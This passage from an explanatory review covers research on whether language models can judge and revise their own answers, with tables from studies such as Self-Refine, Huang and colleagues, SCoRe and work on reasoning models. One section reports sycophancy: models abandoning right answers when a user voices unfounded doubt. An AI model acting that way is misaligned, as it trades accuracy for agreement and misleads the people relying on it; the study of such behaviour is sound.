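| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Average change, all 14 models | −0.76 | −0.99 | +0.06 |

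On the open-ended instructions, the average change was −0.06 points out of ten. Only LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on trivia, showed statistically significant improvements in the experiment. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at answering. Giving LLaMA-2 chat models more worked examples or having them reason before choosing barely changed the result.

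The averages obscure differences between models. LLaMA-2 7B lost almost 17 points on trivia, while the other 13 models gained an average of 0.2. The strongest models gained a little on nearly every task, but they are old, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense.

A model that judges well may still gain little, because the gain also depends on how often its answers differ in quality. If all its candidates for a question are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge gains nothing. GPT-4-turbo could have gained at most 6.4 points on school maths, because random picks were already right 93.6% of the time.

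The models of Saunders and colleagues gave better answers when they chose among their own attempts, unlike those of Jiang and colleagues. This may be because Saunders and colleagues trained their models on thousands of human judgments of flawed and flawless summaries, while Jiang and colleagues only prompted theirs.

How well models choose also depends on the wrong answers they are given. In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided the wrong maths answers by 100. The models then chose much better, and on trivia they beat random picks by a wide margin. They could reject answers that were obviously out of place, but not their own mistakes. This fits the worry about shared errors, since a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible.

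The two exceptions were Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, older Google models that learned partly by filling in missing passages of text instead of only predicting the next token. When choosing among its own answers, Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on trivia and 6.0 on questions about misconceptions, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training favours producing answers over judging them. However, the two kinds of model also differ in their training data, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

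### Producing what a model cannot judge

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) report that, compared with people, models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 datasets, including continuing a dialogue, answering questions about a text and summarising news. In one version, the model wrote a response and crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model picked the correct response from several options. People provided a baseline for both versions.

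On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing responses but worse at picking the right one. This was true of both models on seven datasets. When asked to pick the correct summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong summaries were about unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. People remained accurate even with the subtle errors.

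West and colleagues define the paradox as a model understanding less than would be expected of a person who writes equally well. Suppose people write acceptable responses 85% of the time and pick the right option 95% of the time, while a model scores 90% on both. The model fits the definition, even though it scores no worse at judging answers than at producing them. The two scores also measure different skills, because many continuations of a dialogue are acceptable but the multiple-choice version accepts only one option. We therefore can't subtract one from the other to get a generation-verification gap.

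The options came from the datasets or from the researchers, so the test doesn't measure how well a model judges its own answers. In a separate test, West and colleagues had the models write a passage and then answer questions about it. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. West and colleagues assumed that people would answer questions about their own passages almost perfectly, but did not test this.

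### When a weak judge still helps

A validator can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right, and then judges each answer, accepting 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right answers | 32 | 8 |
| 60 wrong answers | 18 | 42 |

The model accepts 50 answers, and 32 of them (64%) are right, compared with 40% before the check.

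In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the validator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This is greater than *p* whenever *a* is greater than *b*, so the filter helps if the validator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and does harm if the reverse is true.

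The condition is easy to meet. Suppose a validator accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. On the 100 answers, 40 of which are right, it gives only 54 correct verdicts, fewer than the 60 it would give by rejecting everything. Yet 46% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 40% of all the answers. The filter would also help Gemma 3 27B with its quiz answers, since about 82% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.5% overall.

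How much this helps depends on whether the model can produce a different answer. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, and a program keeps asking until the validator accepts an answer. The program will need two attempts per question on average, and 64% of its final answers will be right. If the model instead always gets the same 40 of 100 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 60, asking again changes nothing. The program could withhold rejected answers, and 64% of the answers it gave would then be right, but it would give only 32 right answers instead of 40.

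Checking twice has a similar limit. If the second check made its mistakes independently of the first, answers that passed both would be right 83% of the time. But if the model checks the same way each time, the second check accepts the same answers and the figure stays at 64%.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

Davidson and colleagues argue that different kinds of generation-verification gap have different causes. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap arises when a solution is harder to find than to check. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but cannot match it. For example, models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own, but nobody has an objective score for such preferences.

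They studied factual gaps with invented facts, because it is almost impossible to find out how often a model has seen a real fact. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics, and worded each fact in 10 different sentences. One sentence was "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". They trained eight open models, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences.

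During training, the researchers repeatedly asked each model "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and also asked it to judge right and wrong answers. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones counted equally, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%. The researchers also reversed half the verification questions ("is the Answer incorrect?"), because models may tend to agree with whatever the prompt suggests.

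All eight models learned to verify answers before they learned to generate them. For a while, a model could judge whether a proposed cure for the invented disease was correct but could not name the cure itself. The gap usually closed with more training, but it remained in Microsoft's smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

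They then continued training on about 1,000 sentences about other facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them fell more slowly and levelled off. It levelled off at a higher point in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one, as if researchers had found a different cure. The models then gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to judge them. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old cure was wrong, so training gave the models no reason to reject it. If models judge answers partly by whether a pairing seems familiar, that would explain why they can judge answers before they can produce them, and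 why they still accept outdated ones.

These were short, clear, repeated statements, which real training data rarely are. To see whether larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on events from 2002 to 2024. They chose stock index closing prices, which many sources report, basketball scores, which fewer sources report, and winning lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage. Results fell into three regimes:

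1. With too little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the fact.
2. With more coverage, they could verify it better than they could produce it.
3. With enough coverage, they could do both.

More recent events tended to be further along this sequence, and better-covered subjects reached the last regime earlier. Lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year. Davidson and colleagues couldn't see the training data, so they used coverage as a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in it.

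For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 to judge both scores, and the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible results:

| | Rejects Bob's score | Accepts Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
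| Accepts Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

The model settles the dispute in about 73% of cases, nearly always in Alice's favour. But the wrong scores in this test were corrupted versions of the right ones, and models may have more trouble rejecting their own mistakes, as Jiang and colleagues found.

More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve generation or overall verification. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The gap was wider in the smaller versions of both companies' models, which were often about as good as the larger ones at accepting right statements but worse at rejecting wrong ones.

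The large models also confused old and new facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song held a particular place in the US singles chart in a given week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

### A theorem linking generation to classification

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that a generator's error rate is at least about twice the error rate of a certain classifier. This is only a lower bound, so it does not show that a model with a good validator must also be a good generator.

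Take one question with *V* valid responses and *E* wrong ones. The classifier uses the generator's own probabilities. If the generator gives a response a probability above 1/*E*, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise it labels it wrong. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on a set in which half the examples are valid responses from the training data and half are wrong responses picked evenly at random. They assume that the training data contain no errors. The theorem is

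generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the generator gives to responses above the threshold and the share of the training data that those responses make up.

Half of the test examples are valid and half are wrong, so twice the classification error equals the share of wrong examples above the threshold plus the share of valid examples below it.

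- Every wrong response above the threshold has a generator probability of more than 1/*E*. The generator must therefore give these responses at least as much total probability as their share of all wrong responses.
- The generator puts at least as much probability below the threshold as the training data do, minus δ. Valid responses below the threshold can account for at most *V*/*E* of this probability, because there are at most *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest must be on wrong responses.

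Adding these amounts gives the lower bound on the probability of a wrong response.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, and never answer "I don't know". There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier labels every response an error. This is correct for the wrong dates but not for the two valid responses, so its error rate is 50%. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

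The bound is weaker when there are few wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues replace the 2 with 2(1 − 1/*C*), which is 1 when there are two options. This version of the bound also uses the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve.

The theorem shows that a high classification error implies a high generation error. It puts no upper limit on generation error, so a low classification error doesn't guarantee good answers. The classifier is also a cut-off applied to the generator's probabilities, rather than a model prompted to judge an answer. As the example of the noble gases showed, those probabilities depend on how common an answer is as well as on whether it is right. A model could therefore answer "Is this correct?" perfectly and still give most of its probability to wrong answers.

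The result also applies mainly to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training tends to make δ small. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can make δ so large that the bound is of little use. We can therefore conclude less from the theorem about the chat models used in most of these experiments.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time. Their result does not rule out that the model could recognise some of these errors when prompted, as models did with invented cures in the study by Davidson and colleagues.

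### Where the gap is positive, absent or reversed

The evidence that models judge answers better than they produce them is strongest for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall. Models also judge better than they produce on some tasks that have a shortcut for checking answers, such as the true-or-false puzzles, and on summaries when they have learned to judge them from human examples.

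The gap is small or absent when a model has seen a fact very often or hardly at all. This may explain why Yuda Song and colleagues, as cited by Davidson and colleagues, found no gap for Qwen-2 on a standard set of factual questions. The models that Jiang and colleagues prompted also had almost no gap on average, even in maths, where a solution can sometimes be checked by a different method.

But maths results do not all agree. Feng and colleagues found a positive average gap in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and reduced it by 26 to 40% by training the models on one another's answers. Saunders and colleagues had also found a positive gap on addition, using models they had trained to judge sums. So whether there is a gap depends on the type of task, how the model learned to judge, and whether its answers vary enough for judgment to make a difference.

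Some models, such as LLaMA-2 7B, which lost 17 points on trivia, are clearly worse at judging answers than at producing them, but these are mostly weaker models. GPT-4 failed to pick the right news summary, which suggests that judging can also be harder when many responses would be acceptable but the wrong options contain subtle errors. Davidson and colleagues consider the difference between their results and those of West and colleagues an open question, since the two groups tested different kinds of task.

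## What happens when a model is asked to check and revise its own reasoning?

A model may be able to improve its answers by judging them and rewriting the ones it judges wrong. In 2023 several research groups reported gains from such methods. Others then tested the idea on reasoning problems and found that revision usually lowered accuracy.

### Early reports of success

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model without further training. The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and then rewrites the answer to follow the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model's first reply contains nothing about the game. The model notes this in its feedback and writes a more engaging reply. In another, the model makes a piece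 of code run faster.

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed a similar method for agents, which are systems that use a language model to act over many steps. After each attempt, the environment returns a signal, such as success or failure. The method turns this signal into a written summary and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22% over 12 rounds on a set of decision-making tasks, 20% on questions that require several facts, and up to 11% on Python programming.

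A Reflexion agent receives external feedback on whether it has failed. The model in Self-Refine relies only on its own feedback, which is called intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that could correct itself this way would not give the right answer in the first place.

### Answer, review, revise

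Huang and colleagues took most of their prompts from earlier papers that had reported improvements. The model first solves the problem and explains its reasoning. It is then prompted to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and finally to improve the answer based on those problems. The review and revision can be repeated.

GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA), and 100 questions that require recalling several facts from memory (HotpotQA). To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before revision, after one revision and after two.

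| Model | School maths | Common sense | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 | 26.0 → 25.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 | 49.0 → 49.0 → 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 | – |

No model finished with a higher score than it started with. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of three questions out of 200 on school maths. But Llama-2 lost 25 percentage points on the same problems. GPT-3.5, which started at 75.8% on common-sense questions, lost 38 points after one revision, so it must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones.

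Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the common-sense questions often seem relevant, so a prompt to find problems can lead the model to choose one of them. On school maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

GPT-3.5 did correct its answer to a problem about Christina, who needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The model first removed the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice, and got $18. In its review, it wrote that it had been wrong to use 0.75 bags per invited guest, then multiplied 16 by 0.75 to get 12 bags and the right answer, $24. The problem itself gives the 0.75 figure, so the correction looks more like solving the problem again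 than finding the mistake.

In one failed case, GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When the prompt then told it to find problems with its answer, it wrongly said it had made a mistake in calculating his spending.

### Using the right answer to decide when to stop

Some of the earlier gains came from experiments in which a program stopped the revision as soon as the model's answer matched the known right answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school maths and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. GPT-4's rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on maths and from 82.0% to 85.5% on common-sense questions.

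In this setup, the model is asked to revise only wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall, and the model can tell from the request that its last answer was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, knowing this helps a lot, even if the model then guesses at random. With five options, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that is wrong too, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would therefore correct half of the wrong answers, because 1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 1/2. For GPT-3.5, this would raise accuracy on common-sense questions from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0% by guessing, well above the 85.5% it reached by revising.

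### The break-even condition

Without a label to stop it, a model can both repair and spoil answers, and whether revision helps depends on the balance. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right. Let the repair rate *r* be the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate *d* the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Then

accuracy after revision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

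Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pd*. In other words, *r*/*d* must be greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and revision repairs 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 2% of its right ones. It repairs 10 answers and spoils 19, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%. Because the model starts with 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones, revision raises its accuracy only if the repair rate, *r*, is more than 19 times the damage rate, *d*, and here it is ten times. At these rates, revision helps only models whose initial accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), or 90.9%.

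This makes it harder for strong models to gain from revision on easy questions. GPT-3.5 got 75.9% of the school maths problems right, so to raise its score it had to correct wrong answers at slightly more than three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. GPT-4 got 95.5% right, which left only nine wrong answers to correct in its sample of 200, so it had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

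Revising answers improves accuracy under stricter conditions than filtering them does, because the model has to replace a rejected answer with a better one and may spoil a right answer that it wrongly rejects. Based on estimates from its quiz answers, Gemma 3 27B would repair about 16% of its wrong answers. Its initial accuracy was 75.5%, so revision would help only if the model spoiled less than about 5% of its right answers.

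### Comparing revision with other uses of the same effort

A revised answer requires at least three calls to the model, so a fair test should also compare revision with other methods that use the same number of calls. One alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer.

Huang and colleagues compared this with multi-agent debate. In their version, three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a question, read each other's solutions and answered again, for up to two rounds. On school maths, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

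| Number of responses | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote over the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helps because it is a kind of voting, not because of the criticism. They didn't run this comparison for the review-and-revise method, but one revision also takes three calls, and it lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 75.1%.

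A vague first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on a task in which the model writes text using 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the share it includes. Their first prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to include all of them, but their feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. They reported that revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to tell the model to include "ALL" the concepts, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% without revision. Applying the Self-Refine prompts afterwards lowered this to 75.1%.

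### "Are you sure?"

Users often ask a model to check an answer by expressing doubt about it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, respond to such doubt. Each model answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers, a simulated user challenged the answer, and the researchers recorded whether the model confirmed or changed it. They ran 67,640 of these conversations on seven tasks, including science questions, legal questions and spotting logical fallacies.

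On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The wording of the challenge had a large effect:

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| A claim to have a PhD in linguistics and to disagree | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| A claim that a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
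| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

The last three challenges go beyond asking for a check by telling the model, without evidence, that someone thinks it is wrong. Laban and colleagues interpret the changes as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training Mistral-7B, an open model, on artificial conversations of this kind reduced the loss of accuracy by 60%.

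All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their second responses carried some information about which answers were wrong, but not enough to pass the break-even point. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Since its first answers were right 88.4% of the time on average, it lost about 9.2 right answers per 100 questions. It changed only about 3.5 of its 11.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it would have lost accuracy even if all of those changes had been corrections. These averages combine very different tasks, but they imply a loss of at least 5.7 percentage points, and the measured loss was 6.4.

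### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

If the wording of a challenge affects how many answers a model changes, a prompt to "find problems" may do so too. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that Huang and colleagues' use of this prompt biased the models towards changing their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When prompted to find problems, it reasoned that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When a neutral prompt asked it to verify whether its response was the most appropriate, it kept "field".

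Liu and colleagues tested four models on six datasets, using three sets of prompts. Set 1 came from Huang and colleagues. Set 2 removed the negative phrases and asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. Set 3 also avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect". The table gives the average percentage of right answers.

| Model | First answer | Set 1: find problems | Set 2: correct or incorrect? | Set 3: neutral |
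|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

With the neutral prompts, all four models improved by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant, but they are uneven. GPT-3.5 gained 16 points on the 100 questions that require several facts, but it answered only one more of the 1,221 common-sense questions correctly.

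They also recommend setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. If the model gives "yes, the answer is right" a probability of α at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*))

With α = 0.6, the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. At a temperature of 1, it therefore gives the less likely verdict 40% of the time and will lose some right answers by chance.

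The effect should be smaller when the model writes its reasons before its verdict, because by then the verdict is almost settled and α is close to 0 or 1. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict first, and its revisions got worse as the temperature rose. GPT-4 gave its reasons first, and temperature barely affected it. The order also mattered at zero temperature. When GPT-3.5 answered the common-sense questions without a chain of thought, checking with the verdict first lowered its accuracy from 75.35% to 74.77%, while checking with the reasons first raised it to 75.92%, the same as with a chain of thought and no check.

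But temperature can't explain most of the earlier losses. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, and Laban and colleagues also had their models always pick the most likely token. In Liu and colleagues' results at zero temperature, GPT-4-Turbo lost more than eight points when prompted to find problems.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Huang and colleagues also tried a milder prompt that told GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. After two rounds, its accuracy had fallen by only half a percentage point on each dataset, which is one question out of 200. So a mild prompt changes accuracy by about a percentage point, up or down. In their tables, Liu and colleagues compare the revised answers only with single first answers, not with a majority vote over the same number of calls.

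Their largest average gains came from a separate test of the Qwen 2.5 models on three datasets. With neutral prompts, the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 73.7% to 85.4% on average, and from 74.5% to 88.6% on school maths. But the 3-billion-parameter version started much higher, at 85.2%. A larger model of the same family would normally do better, so something other than its reasoning, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered its first score and been easy to fix in revision.

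### Why published results conflict

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on self-correction and argues that papers often address different questions. Some test whether a model can correct itself using only its own abilities, while others test whether outside information can improve on the best first answer the model could have given. Readers can easily mistake a positive answer to one question for a positive answer to the other.

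Reflexion shows that models can use feedback from their environment, but not that they could have produced that feedback themselves. In Self-Refine's writing task, the model used only its own feedback, but a clearer prompt would have improved the first answer it revised.

Kamoi and colleagues found no study, up to mid-2024, in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using feedback it had been prompted to produce. They found that self-correction works well when the model gets reliable feedback from an outside source. For example, running a program's tests shows whether the code works, and the error message often shows what went wrong. They also found that large-scale training can teach models to correct themselves, and that some tasks are unusually well suited to self-correction.

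### Training a model to revise

Rewarding a model whenever its second answer is right might not teach it to revise, because the model could earn that reward by getting its first answer right and repeating it. Training would then improve the first answers and teach the model not to change them.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces a method called SCoRe to avoid this. The first stage rewards the model for a right second answer and penalises it for moving its first answers away from those of the original model. The model can't earn more by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second is better than the first. The bonus is negative if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero if it repeats its first answer.

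On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. According to Kumar and colleagues, this was the first significantly positive gain from intrinsic self-correction. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell further, from 15.8% to 1.4%, so most of the benefit came from teaching the model when to leave an answer alone. At the trained model's rates, revision would help as long as fewer than about 91% of first answers were right.

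The method also worked on code. After the model was trained on one set of simple programming exercises, its score on a different set, HumanEval, rose 12.2 points from the first attempt to the second.

Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with ordinary training on pairs of wrong and right answers. The model trained on pairs repaired a fixed set of faulty programs nearly as well as the SCoRe model, but it was worse than the original model at correcting its own attempts. They take this as evidence that a model has to practise on its own mistakes during training.

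### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, often write phrases like "wait" and "let me check" in their chains of thought, and many researchers have assumed that this checking makes them more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined how often it changes an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line in which the reasoning reached a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%.

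Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

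The 2% figure understates how well these models correct themselves, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Responses were 29.9% shorter, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. So when the model was allowed to continue, it fixed about a fifth of its wrong first answers, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong.

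These models are therefore past the break-even point, unlike most of those that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023. Revision corrects few of their answers, but it spoils even fewer. Kang and colleagues may also be undercounting corrections, because when a model notices a bad step before reaching an answer, they treat the correction as part of the first attempt.

They then tested whether training improves the reflections. They took correct responses from two reasoning models, cut them off after the first, second and later candidate answers, up to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each version with the same total number of tokens. The models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a 7-billion-parameter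 model, raising its first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 points.

Showing models more examples of successful correction didn't help either. Kang and colleagues trained models on datasets in which the share of responses with a wrong answer that was later corrected ranged from 0% to 100%. At every share, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one was between about 4% and 6%. This fits the failure of training on pairs in the SCoRe experiments, where models also learned from finished examples of correction rather than from rewards for correcting their own mistakes.

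### Prompting for a better diagnosis

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote when they checked their answers to maths problems. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, each time by fixing the format rather than the mathematics. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

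The models rarely tried to work out what had caused an error. In one exception, DeepSeek-R1 used the coordinates in a diagram's drawing code to calculate that a triangle had an area of 81, but the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of that triangle. The model concluded that the diagram was not drawn to the problem's scale, stopped using the coordinates and started again.

Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They removed the reasoning that followed that answer and added instructions and examples that told the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened otherwise, and change its strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 problems right (69%).

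This is much higher than the repair rates in the other experiments, and suggests that the models had the knowledge to solve many of these problems. But the researchers used the right answers to select only cases the models had got wrong, so the experiment has the same weakness as using labels to decide when to stop. It can't show how often the prompt would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. If the prompt repaired 69% of wrong answers but also spoiled 15% of right ones, a model that started at 87% accuracy would lose about four points. We also can't tell from this result how many of the 62 cases the models would have got right by simply trying again.

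On other tasks, much of the gain can come from having a second attempt. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions in the style of a well-known psychology test. One question from the test asks for the price of a ball, given that buying it with a bat comes to $1.10 and that the bat is dearer by $1.00. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question.

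Three language models judged the questions. If a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain why and try again. The model was told which questions had failed, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries broke the same kind of rule as before, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Asking for replacements without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection.

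The models could also state a rule while breaking it. When told to avoid questions from the test, o4-mini chose a puzzle about lily pads that spread across a lake. It wrongly reasoned that the puzzle was not on the test, and on its second attempt it chose the same puzzle for the same reason. In this task, the models marketed for reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others. However, each model had only eight sessions, and the language models' judgments agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

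Newer models may check their work more effectively. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a 2025 model and the newest in these experiments. It was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote about three times as many reasoning steps. In MiniMax-M2, unlike in the earlier models, checking was more common in responses that ended with the right answer. This is only a correlation, and the model still rarely looked for the cause of an error.

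## Must a model find an error before it can fix it?

Most of these models lost accuracy when they revised their reasoning without outside help. Either they didn't find their mistakes, or they found them and couldn't fix them. An experimenter can test which explanation is right by telling a model where its mistake is. If finding the mistake was the obstacle, the model should now be able to fix it.

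### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a large Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, with the first mistake marked in each faulty solution. For four of the puzzles, at least three people checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. A program did most of the checking for the fifth.

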